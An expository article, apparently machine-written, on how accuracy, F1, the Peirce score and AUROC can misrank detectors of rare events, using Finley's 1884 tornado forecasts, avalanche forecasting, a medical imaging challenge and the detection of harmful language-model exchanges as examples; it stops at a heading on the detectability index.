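# Whether aggregate scores can misrank detectors of rare events

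## Rare-event detection and what counts as misranking

Rare-event detection is the task of finding a few real events among a much larger number of harmless cases. Banks look for fraudulent payments, hospitals for early tumours in endoscopy images, and companies that serve language models for the few exchanges in which a model helps somebody do harm. A detector is a classifier that gives each case a score and flags the case when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually have several detectors and compare them by a single number. Accuracy is an old choice, and it was already causing problems with the tornado forecasts of 1884. The area under the ROC curve is the standard choice in much of the field today.

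An aggregate score can be very high for a detector that is close to useless on rare events. It can also misrank two detectors, meaning that it puts them in the wrong order, so a developer who picks the higher score gets the worse tool. A score can make a detector look far better than it is without causing misranking.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A detector's score is a real number that rises with the detector's evidence that a case is a real event. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) points out that the score need not be a probability, or even positive. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold for flagging a case, and each decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a real event that the detector flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a harmless case that the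 detector flags, and a true negative is one it lets through. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) applies the same categories to systems that watch over language-model agents, where false positives are false alarms and false negatives are missed risk.

Two rates summarise a detector's results at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real events that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, so the operator gets more detections by accepting more false alarms.

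The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the loosest. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event scores above a randomly chosen harmless case. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, describe how to calculate it from every possible pair of one event and one harmless case. A pair counts as 1 if the event has the higher score, ½ if the scores are tied and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs. This average equals the area because, ties aside, each harmless case contributes one thin vertical strip under the curve, and the strip's height is the share of events that score above that case. AUROC is therefore 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores cases at random.

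Neither axis of the ROC plot depends on how common the events are. TPR is the fraction of events that the detector flags, and FPR is the fraction of harmless cases that it flags. Doubling the number of harmless cases therefore doesn't change the curve, as long as the mix of easy and difficult ones stays the same.

### What rarity does to precision

The person who reads the alerts sees something else: precision, the share of flagged cases that are real events. Precision does depend on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real events. With π for prevalence, the relation is

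precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose a language model handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges but also raises about 10,000 false alerts. Its precision is 0.9%, so a reviewer has to open some 112 alerts to find each harmful exchange.

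People who see only the two rates tend to guess a much higher figure. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for computer security. Its example is a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. Precision depends much less on the TPR. If the TPR drops from 100% to 70% at that same FPR, precision falls only from 66% to 58%.

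Dividing real alerts by false ones makes the reason plain:

real alerts / false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

In the example of the million exchanges, the ratio of real to false alerts is 1/9,999 times 90, or about 1 to 111. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would hardly change that. For half of the alerts to be real, the FPR would have to fall from 1% to roughly 0.009%.

Prevalence enters the formula as a factor that is the same for every detector, so if two detectors keep their operating points, a change in prevalence moves both precisions but cannot reverse their order. It can, however, turn a small gap into a large one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, including one named AIDE-PROGAN and an ensemble of several detectors. At a prevalence of 1%, which the paper considers plausible for a general stream of content, AIDE-PROGAN has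 a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high. On a test set in which half of the images are synthetic, the same operating points would give about 99% and 94%.

Balanced test sets are fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must predict from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to do something unethical, consists of 1,000 paired ethical and unethical sequences of actions. The pairing allows a controlled comparison, but it also fixes the prevalence of unethical sequences at one half, far above what an operator would expect in ordinary use.

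### The definition of misranking

Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, describe the evaluation of a classifier as a random experiment in which one draws a case from some source, looks up its true class, runs the classifier on its features, and records the true class and the classifier's verdict. The classifier's performance is the probability distribution of the recorded pairs, and they define a score as any function that turns this distribution into a number. For a detector whose threshold can still be changed, one would record its numerical output instead of the verdict. Either way, a score such as precision or AUROC depends on the population the cases are drawn from as well as on the detector.

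Let M(D, Q) be an aggregate score, a number that summarises detector D's performance on population Q over many thresholds or many kinds of case. Examples are AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Let T(D, Q) be a task measure, a number for how well D does the job its users need it to do. Škvára and colleagues give two examples from security work. An officer who can investigate only k incidents a day cares about the precision among the k highest-scoring cases. Makers of anti-virus software care about the TPR at a fixed and very low FPR, on the order of 1 in 10,000 or less according to the experts Škvára and colleagues consulted.

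If higher is better for both numbers, M misranks detectors A and B on Q, relative to T, when

M(A, Q) > M(B, Q) while T(A, Q) < T(B, Q).

The comparison uses a single population and the true values of both measures for that population, not estimates from a sample. A tie on either measure does not count as misranking.

The condition is the mirror image of one that Ling, Huang and Zhang, in *AUC*, set up to compare AUROC with accuracy. They call two measures consistent if no pair of classifiers exists for which one measure is higher and the other lower. AUROC and accuracy fail this test on lists of as few as six cases, and an example with ten shows how. Take five events (+) and five harmless cases (−), line them up from the lowest score to the highest, and flag the top five:

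- Detector A: − − − + + | − − + + +
- Detector B: + − − − − | + + + + −

Detector A puts 21 of the 25 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.84, and detector B only 16, an AUROC of 0.64. But A raises two false alarms and misses two events, an error rate of 40%, whereas B makes one mistake of each kind, an error rate of 20%. B's nine misordered pairs all involve one event with a very low score or one harmless case with a very high score, which count as only two errors. AUROC therefore misranks the two detectors for someone who must flag exactly five cases and get as many right as possible.

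Ling and colleagues compared every pair of possible orderings of 16 cases, half of them events. When both AUC and accuracy differed within a pair, they disagreed about which ordering was better 6.5% of the time. This offers only limited reassurance about rare-event detection, because the lists were balanced, every possible ordering counted equally, and the study compared AUC with accuracy rather than with performance under a tight limit on false alarms.

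When the task measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR, AUROC can misrank two detectors only if their ROC curves cross. If one detector's curve is nowhere below the other's, its AUROC and its TPR at any given FPR are at least as high. Rankings do reverse in practice when the FPR limit is tight. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting language models reason before answering improved overall accuracy in detecting unsafe text and hallucinations, but that at an FPR of 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier had a TPR of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

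### Three things that are not misranking

One medical competition provides examples of three other complaints about evaluation that resemble this one. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, in which 11 teams built detectors for early tumours in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set held 23,176 images without a tumour and 3,232 with one. Tumours are much rarer in routine check-ups, so the organisers also drew 1,000 resamples, each with all the tumour-free images and one tumour image for every hundred of them. Their main measure was precision at the threshold where a detector finds 90% of the tumours.

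An aggregate score can be misleadingly high for every detector and still rank them correctly. The winning team, IMSY, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, but with 100 negatives to each positive, its precision at 90% recall was 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. A hospital that expected few false alarms because of the AUROC would be badly disappointed, but it would still have bought the right detector, since IMSY came first most often on both measures. The remedy is to report precision at the real prevalence, since AUROC doesn't measure it and switching to another detector wouldn't help.

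A ranking can also be wrong because the sample was small. IMSY ranked first on precision at 90% recall in 60.0% of the resamples and the team UT in 30.0%. Each resample contained only about 230 tumour images, so an organiser with one such sample could easily have ranked another team first. Collecting more events reduces this kind of error but not misranking, which occurs when the true values of two measures put the detectors in different orders.

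The order of detectors can also change when the population changes. On the resamples, UT had the highest AUPRC, with a median of 0.532. On the full test set, where about one image in eight shows a tumour, IMSY had the highest, at 0.822. Chance is a poor explanation for the switch, since three teams other than IMSY together took first place on AUPRC in more than 99% of the resamples. Each order can be right for its own mixture of images, but it would be a mistake to assume that it holds for the other. A change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC, but a change in the kind of harmless cases can. Hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble real events, may be scarce in a test set of everyday conversation and plentiful among chemistry students' questions, so a detector that leads on one set may trail on the other.

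RARE25 also seems to contain a case of misranking in the strict sense. On the same images and at the same prevalence (100 to 1), UT scored higher than IMSY on AUPRC but lower on precision at 90% recall. The second comparison is somewhat uncertain because scores varied between resamples.

### Why the question needs a task

All of this assumes that someone has chosen T. In the example of a million exchanges, detector B at its earlier operating point finds 90 harmful exchanges and raises about 10,000 false alerts. If detector A has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, it finds 60 and raises about 1,000 false alerts. A is the better choice if three reviewers can read a total of 1,500 alerts. If each alert only triggers a quick automatic check, B finds 50% more harmful exchanges and its extra false alerts matter little. The two operating points alone therefore don't determine which detector is better.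 Piérard and colleagues observe that people who work with ROC plots readily agree that one classifier is better when both of its rates are better, but that few will pick one when one rate is better and the other worse.

A proper task measure would also allow a different threshold for each detector. With a stricter threshold, B might find 70 harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1% and so beat A for the three reviewers too. A false-alarm budget, the highest FPR or number of false alerts that a deployment allows, therefore makes a usable task measure, because it lets us compare what each detector can find within the same limit.

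Piérard and colleagues consider a task ill-defined until its user has specified, explicitly or implicitly, how satisfying each possible outcome is. They also include importance, the weight the application gives each outcome, so two users who agree on what a correct answer is can still rank the same detectors differently. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026), which builds on the same theory, holds that no score is better than the others in general and that the choice depends on what the application needs. Competition organisers often don't explain why they chose their scores. A review of 150 biomedical image analysis contests, cited by Piérard and colleagues, found a justification in only 23% of cases.

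## Accuracy and other scores computed at one threshold

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the simplest way to score a detector at a fixed threshold. Its weakness with rare events became public in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported on his tornado forecasts. Within months his critics had proposed several replacements, some of which meteorologists and machine-learning researchers still use. The replacements avoid accuracy's worst failure, but they can rank the same forecasters differently.

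### Finley's tornado forecasts

Finley's forecasts covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. From March to May 1884 he stated twice a day whether conditions in each district favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
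| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Forecasters call these 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert said Finley's "serious fallacy" was to assume that forecasting a tornado and forecasting none were equally difficult, even though tornadoes were so rare.

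Correct negatives made up 99% of Finley's correct forecasts, so his accuracy depends very little on how he did when there was a tornado. With the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have been 95.6% if he had missed all 51 tornadoes and 97.4% if he had caught them all. Even 97.4% is lower than the accuracy of never forecasting a tornado. Compared with never raising an alert, each hit adds one correct decision and each false alarm removes one. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that never raises an alert only if more than half of its alerts are real, and only 28% of Finley's were. The detector in the earlier example of a million exchanges has an accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 99.99% for a detector that flags nothing.

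Finley's forecasts were nonetheless much better than guesswork. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate that his 28 hits were over 15 times as many as he could have expected from 100 warnings issued at random. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) considers a case in which Finley tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only on heads. Dropping forecasts at random in this way would have left him with about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, and raised his accuracy to 97.4%.

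This is misranking in the strict sense for anyone who wants to catch as many tornadoes as possible with at most 100 warnings. Accuracy does give the right order for a user who considers a false alarm exactly as bad as a miss, and that user would have been better off without Finley's warnings. But few people who live in the path of tornadoes consider the two errors equally bad.

### The threat score, F1 and the Peirce skill score

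One repair is to leave correct negatives out. Gilbert proposed the ratio

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms),

which for Finley is 28/123, or 0.23. Gilbert was not satisfied with it, because its value depends on how common the event is, and he went on to devise a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance (0.216 for Finley). The simpler ratio survived anyway. Murphy traces two rediscoveries, as the "threat score" in 1949 and as the "critical success index" in 1975. The first came from rainfall forecasters whose tables, like Finley's, consisted mostly of correct negatives.

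Machine-learning researchers more often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Finley's F1 is 56/151, or 0.37. It is higher than his threat score, T, only because F1 equals 2T/(1 + T). The two scores therefore always rank detectors in the same order, so reporting both adds no evidence about which detector is better.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different approach in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. A guesser warns equally often before tornadoes and before quiet weather, so subtracting one rate from the other removes the guesser's contribution and leaves the infallible share:

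Peirce skill score = TPR − FPR.

Finley's TPR was 54.9% and his FPR 2.6%, a difference of 0.52. On a ROC plot, this difference is the height of the operating point above the diagonal line that represents guessing. In medicine it is called Youden's index. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose the threshold at which it reports how often its model correctly recognises abnormalities in medical scans.

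Both the threat score and the Peirce score are zero for a forecaster who never warns, and both fall when Finley tosses his coin. But they rank Finley and a hypothetical forecaster who warns far more often, with 46 hits and 400 false alarms in the same three months, in opposite orders.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Threat score | F1 | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 28 | 72 | 96.6% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
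| Finley with a coin | 14 | 37 | 97.4% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Hypothetical forecaster | 46 | 400 | 85.6% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Never a tornado | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothetical forecaster is clearly better than Finley on the Peirce score and clearly worse on the threat score and F1.

### How many false alarms one more hit is worth

Each score implies a limit on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for one extra hit. Under accuracy, the limit is one. Under the Peirce score, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so the limit is 54, the number of quiet cases for each tornado. Under the threat score, the limit is one divided by the current score, or about 4.4 for Finley. The hypothetical forecaster gets 18 more hits than Finley but 328 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra hit, so it ranks above Finley under the Peirce score and below him under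 accuracy and the threat score.

The Peirce score therefore suits a task in which a miss is worse than a false alarm by roughly the ratio of harmless cases to real events. This may be reasonable for tornadoes if a warning only sends people to the cellar for an hour. But the ratio grows quickly as events become rarer. In the example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, one more hit would justify up to 9,999 more false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian research centre's page of worked examples, notes that the Peirce score approaches the TPR when events are rare. Doubling Finley's false alarms would lower his Peirce score only from 0.52 to 0.50 but would cut his precision from 28% to 16%. The Peirce score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector when the number of reviewers is limited.

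The threat score and F1 are more useful when people have to deal with every alert and there is no sensible way to count the harmless cases. Finley's 2,752 quiet cases depended on how he divided up the map and the day. Adding 10,000 correct, easy forecasts for calm winter weather would raise his accuracy to 99.3% and cut his FPR from 2.6% to 0.6%, but his threat score would stay at 0.23. However, the threat score makes the number of false alarms worth accepting for one more hit depend on the detector's current score, and few users have a limit that changes this way. At a threat score of 0.01, one more hit would be worth 100 false alarms.

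The threat score and F1 also depend on the share of real events in the test set. Suppose the two forecasters kept their TPRs and FPRs but half of the cases in the test set were tornadoes. F1 would then be 0.70 for Finley and 0.88 for the hypothetical forecaster, the reverse of their order at the real prevalence of 1.8%. The order changes at a prevalence of about 14%. A developer who computes F1 on a balanced test set can therefore choose a detector that would have the lower F1 in actual use.

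The Signal Corps worried about false alarms. Its head wrote in 1887 that tornado predictions for a whole state or county would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, because a tornado strikes only a small part of the area. Ebert and Milne add that US forecasters avoided the word "tornado" for many years. Officials this worried about false alarms would have had good reason to prefer Finley to the hypothetical forecaster.

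The two forecasters may be equally good at recognising tornado weather. Stephenson describes a family of curves, similar to ROC curves found in weather forecasting, on which (hits × correct negatives) / (misses × false alarms) stays constant. For Finley's forecasts, this ratio is 45. If he had moved along his curve until he raised 400 false alarms, he would have had about 45 hits, one fewer than the hypothetical forecaster. A score computed at one threshold depends on both the detector and the choice of when to warn, so a large gap between two scores may mostly reflect that choice.

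### The choice of an avalanche forecast

Ebert and Milne use a method for forecasting avalanches to show why this matters. For each new day, the method finds the most similar past days and counts how many had avalanches. It forecasts an avalanche if the count is at least k, so raising k reduces the number of warnings. An earlier study by Heierli and colleagues tested different values of k on Swiss data, where the prevalence of avalanches was 7%, and on Scottish data, where it was 20%.

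| Score | Best k, Switzerland | Best k, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 2 | 3 |
| Heidke | 3 | 5 |

The Heidke skill score measures the improvement in accuracy over chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. It is 0.36 for Finley's forecasts. An avalanche service that switched from the Peirce score to the Heidke score would issue fewer warnings and miss more avalanches. Accuracy rises with k and then levels off, at 90% or more in the Swiss data and about 80% in the Scottish data. At most 30% of the Swiss warnings were correct at any k, so a Swiss service would maximise accuracy by never forecasting an avalanche. Here the scores disagree about the threshold for a single method, but a service that used them to compare two different methods would face the same problem.

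Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that is adequate for events that are both rare and severe. They require a score to correct for lucky hits and to measure how often the observed weather was forecast correctly. Precision instead measures how often forecast events occurred, so they reject it, along with the threat score and F1, which can be written in terms of precision and recall. They also require misses to count for more than false alarms. They illustrate this with two forecasts that are both 98.8% accurate, one with five false alarms and one miss, the other with one false alarm and five misses. The Peirce scores are 0.823 and 0.498, while the Heidke score is 0.619 for both. The threat score and F1 would also be tied, because swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves them unchanged.

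The argument is convincing against accuracy but less convincing as a case for using the Peirce score everywhere. Counting misses more heavily is reasonable, but the Peirce score bases the weight on prevalence rather than harm. One missed avalanche counts as much as 13 false alarms in the Swiss data and 4 in the Scottish data, and nothing suggests that a Swiss avalanche does three times the damage. The objection to precision concerns what counts as skill in a forecaster, but a person who has to act on the warnings still has good reason to ask how many will turn out to be real.

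Ebert and Milne state that they are assessing the quality of forecasts, not their value to a particular user. They also accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score, and that how many are too many depends on the event and on the public's trust. One of their examples is a 40-kilometre stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway at Rogers Pass, which is threatened by more than 130 avalanche paths. Closing the road needlessly is very expensive, and leaving it open at the wrong time can kill people. Choosing k for that road would require an estimate of both harms, which the Peirce score does not include.

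### What happens as events become rarer

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, examine what happens to these scores as the forecast events become more extreme, for example from any rain to 5 millimetres in six hours and then to 15. They assume that the number of warnings per event settles at a constant, β, and that the TPR shrinks as a power of the prevalence π, roughly κπ^δ. The exponent δ describes how fast the forecasts deteriorate. It is 1 for random forecasts and between 0 and 1 for forecasts that are better than random but still get worse as events become more extreme.

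| Score | Approximate value when π is small | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − (1 + β)π | 1 |
| Threat score | κπ^δ / (1 + β) | 0 |
| Heidke score | 2κπ^δ / (1 + β) | 0 |
| Peirce score | κπ^δ | 0 |

The formula for accuracy contains neither κ nor δ. When events are very rare, the forecaster with fewer warnings per event therefore gets the higher accuracy, regardless of which forecaster finds more events. The other scores fall towards zero for good and mediocre forecasters alike, which gives the misleading impression that nobody can forecast rare events. This mainly affects how high the scores are, not how they rank the forecasters. Stephenson and colleagues could still tell three sets of rainfall forecasts apart by their Peirce scores at high rainfall thresholds, though with difficulty.

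These limits apply when the event becomes more extreme and harder to predict. If a detector keeps its TPR and FPR while the same kind of event becomes less frequent, its Peirce score doesn't change. Its accuracy approaches 1 − FPR, and its threat score still falls to zero because false alarms come to outnumber the events.

The extreme dependency score (EDS) was a response to the vanishing scores. It uses the prevalence and the share of all cases that are hits:

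EDS = 2 log(π) / log(hits / all cases) − 1.

Under the same assumptions, the EDS tends to (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) as events become rarer, so it can settle at a different value for each forecasting system. Perfect forecasts score 1, and the score of random forecasts tends to 0. Stephenson and colleagues tested the EDS on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, after adjusting the thresholds to give as many warnings as events. It settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office's forecasts and about 0.35 for a simple rule that the last six hours' rain would repeat itself. At these values, when an event becomes ten times rarer, the Met Office's TPR falls by about 38% and the simple rule's by about 67%.

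Adjusting the thresholds matters because false alarms don't affect the EDS. Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDS of 0.74, and the hypothetical forecaster's have 0.95. Somebody who forecast a tornado every time would score a perfect 1. Stephenson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the EDS with the number of warnings per event, which is about 2 for Finley, 9 for the hypothetical forecaster and 55 for the one who always warns.

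## How the area under the ROC curve can reverse a ranking

AUROC covers every threshold, so unlike a score computed at one threshold, it does not depend on how often the operator chooses to raise an alert. But when events are rare, almost the whole curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use. A detector can therefore have a higher AUROC than another because it does better at those thresholds, yet do worse at the one its operator needs.

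### When two curves cross

Let R_A(u) be detector A's TPR when its FPR is u. AUROC is the area under this curve, so the difference between two detectors is

AUROC(A) − AUROC(B) = ∫₀¹ [R_A(u) − R_B(u)] du.

If A's TPR is at least as high as B's at every FPR, the bracket is never negative, so A's AUROC is also at least as high as B's. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, calls this global dominance. AUROC can therefore misrank two detectors at a fixed FPR only if their curves cross.

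If two ROC curves cross and their areas differ, the detector with the larger area has a lower true positive rate than the other over some range of false positive rates, which depends on where the curves cross. AUROC misranks the pair for every user whose highest acceptable false positive rate falls in that range.

A detector whose ROC curve dominates another's does not always perform better. Sameni points out that two detectors with identical ROC curves can have different accuracies if both must use a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.5. A detector that dominates on a whole population can also do worse on part of it.

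ROC curves probably cross often. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so the versions they compare have similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared various classifiers on ten datasets and found a classifier that dominated all the others on only one dataset. This is limited evidence that pairs of curves often cross, because a group of classifiers can lack an overall winner even if many of the pairs don't cross. Curves drawn from small samples can also cross by chance.

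### How much weight low false-positive rates get

AUROC gives every FPR the same weight. Hand describes it as the average TPR for someone who regards all FPRs as equally likely. In a service with a million harmless exchanges, that person would consider a budget of 800,000 false alerts as plausible as one of 1,000.

FPRs below 0.1% span one thousandth of the axis, so they get one thousandth of the weight. If one detector caught every event in that range and another caught none, the difference would add only 0.001 to the better detector's lead. On a ROC plot ten centimetres wide, the range is a tenth of a millimetre wide. Škvára and colleagues mention that people who work in security often use a logarithmic scale for the FPR, which makes this part of the curve visible.

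The same imbalance appears when one calculates AUROC from pairs. Each event contributes the share of harmless cases that score below it. If an event moves up from the middle of the harmless cases to their top 10%, its contribution rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If it moves from their top 1% to their top 0.1%, its contribution rises only from 0.990 to 0.999. AUROC therefore gives the first improvement about 44 times as much weight. But the first improvement doesn't help an operator with an FPR limit of 0.1%, because the event still goes unflagged, while the second can turn a miss into a detection.

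Searches for new particles have the same problem. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld et al., 2021) compares methods for finding unusual events among simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It notes that AUROC mostly reflects the TPR at high FPRs, while many searches have to discard far more of the ordinary collisions than those FPRs allow. It therefore also reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

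### Two detectors with normal scores

Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the size of the effect. Both give harmless cases normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector A gives events scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector B gives events scores with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 2, so more of its events have very high or very low scores.

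The difference between the scores of a random event and a random harmless case is then also normal, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. Sameni gives the formula

AUROC = Φ( (μ_event − μ_harmless) / √(σ²_event + σ²_harmless) ),

where μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For A this is Φ(2/√2), or 0.921. For B it is Φ(2.8/√5), or 0.895. Anyone who went by AUROC would choose A.

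An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, because one in a thousand harmless cases scores higher than that. This threshold is 1.09 standard deviations above A's mean score for events, so A catches 14% of them. It is less than 0.15 standard deviations above B's mean score for events, so B catches 44%.

The two curves cross where both detectors have the same TPR at the same threshold, which requires t − 2 = (t − 2.8)/2. The solution is t = 1.2, where both have an FPR of 11.5% and a TPR of 79%. B has the higher TPR at every lower FPR, and A has the higher TPR at every higher one.

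| FPR | False alerts | Events A finds | Events B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 | 44 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37 | 59 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 76 | 78 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 88 | 84 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 98 | 92 |

With 1,000 false alerts, a reviewer opens about 74 alerts for each event that A finds, but only 24 for each event that B finds. To find 44 events with A, reviewers would have to open about 16,000 false alerts.

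A has the higher AUROC because it leads over 88.5% of the FPR range. Its lead there averages about four percentage points, but it adds 0.037 to A's area. B's much larger lead at low FPRs adds 0.010 to B's area, and only 0.0003 of that comes from FPRs below 0.1%. In terms of pairs, B scores 8% of events below the average harmless case, compared with 2% for A, and each of these events ranks below the harmless case in more than half of its pairs.

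AUROC ranks the detectors correctly for some users. If each alert only triggers an automatic check that uses few resources, and the operator can run 200,000 of these checks, A finds four more events than B. But few operators looking for 100 events in a million cases would want to flag a fifth of the cases. Researchers have also measured such reversals on real safety classifiers.

### What an AUROC of 0.99 leaves open

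Even when a detector's AUROC is 0.99, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% can be high or low.

It helps to first rule out ROC curves that are not concave. A curve is concave if it never gets steeper from left to right. Its slope at a threshold is the density of events at that score divided by the density of harmless cases, so on a concave curve a higher score is never weaker evidence of an event. (Many machine-learning researchers, including Hand, call such curves convex.) An operator can repair a dent in a curve by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends, which produces operating points on the straight line between them. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that curves drawn from data are typically not concave. They consist of small steps, so assuming concavity makes AUROC look more informative than it is in practice.

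Let y be the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. A concave curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so the ROC curve must stay on or above the line segments joining (0.1%, y) to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. By Sameni's formula, the area under these two segments is (y + 1 − 0.001)/2. This area cannot exceed 0.99, so y is at most 98.1%.

The lowest possible y can be found by extending a line from the bottom-left corner through (0.1%, y) until it reaches a TPR of 100%. To the right of (0.1%, y), a concave curve through that point cannot rise above this line. Raising the curve to the left of the point would force a flatter slope on the right and lose more area than it gained, at least while y is below 50%. The curve with the largest possible area therefore follows the line up to 100% and then stays there. The triangle above this curve has an area of 0.001/(2y).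 With an AUROC of 0.99, that area can be at most 0.01, so y is at least 5%.

At one extreme, the detector with a TPR of 5% scores 98% of harmless cases below every event but can't distinguish the other 2% from events. At the other, the detector with a TPR of 98.1% scores nearly all events as high as the top 0.1% of harmless cases but can't distinguish the remaining 1.9% of events from the other harmless cases.

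| FPR | TPR if 2% of harmless cases look like events | TPR if 1.9% of events look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 98.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Suppose a million cases include 100 events. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alerts, one of these detectors finds 5 events (a TPR of 5%) and the other finds 98 (98%). But an operator who must not miss any event should choose the first detector, because it can find all 100 with 20,000 false alerts, while the second would have to flag nearly every case.

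The same argument works for other values. For an FPR of u, the TPR of a concave curve lies between

u / (2 × (1 − AUROC)) and 2 × AUROC − 1 + u,

as long as the lower limit is no more than 50%.

| AUROC | Lowest TPR at FPR 0.1% | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 80.1% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 90.1% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 98.1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 99.9% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 can therefore catch four times as many events at this budget as one with an AUROC of 0.99. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.9975 to be guaranteed to catch more events than any detector with a concave ROC curve and an AUROC of 0.60.

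The limits are even wider without concavity. Sameni shows that one operating point limits AUROC to the range from TPR × (1 − FPR) to 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR). For example, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 25% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. Conversely, an AUROC of 0.99 allows any TPR from 0% to 99.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Stein also derives limits on AUROC from a single operating point in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, and finds that they can be tightened for curves he classes as well-behaved.

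Few real detectors would produce the sharp corners of the extreme curves, but smoother curves with the same AUROC can also have very different TPRs at a low FPR. Suppose again that harmless cases have normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, that event scores are also normal, and that AUROC is 0.99. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is then 16% if event scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 58% if it is 1, and 85% if it is 2.

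Detector B's ROC curve in the earlier example isn't quite concave. Hillis and Berbaum (2011), in *Using the Mean-to-Sigma Ratio as a Measure of the Improperness*, explain that ROC curves built from two normal distributions generally have this flaw, which means a higher score is not always stronger evidence of an event. B's event scores spread so widely that, below a score of −0.93, a lower score makes an event more likely. This affects the curve only at FPRs above 82%. Replacing the non-concave part with a straight line would raise B's AUROC by about 0.001, far too little to overtake A, and would leave its TPR at low FPRs unchanged.

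### The detectability index d′

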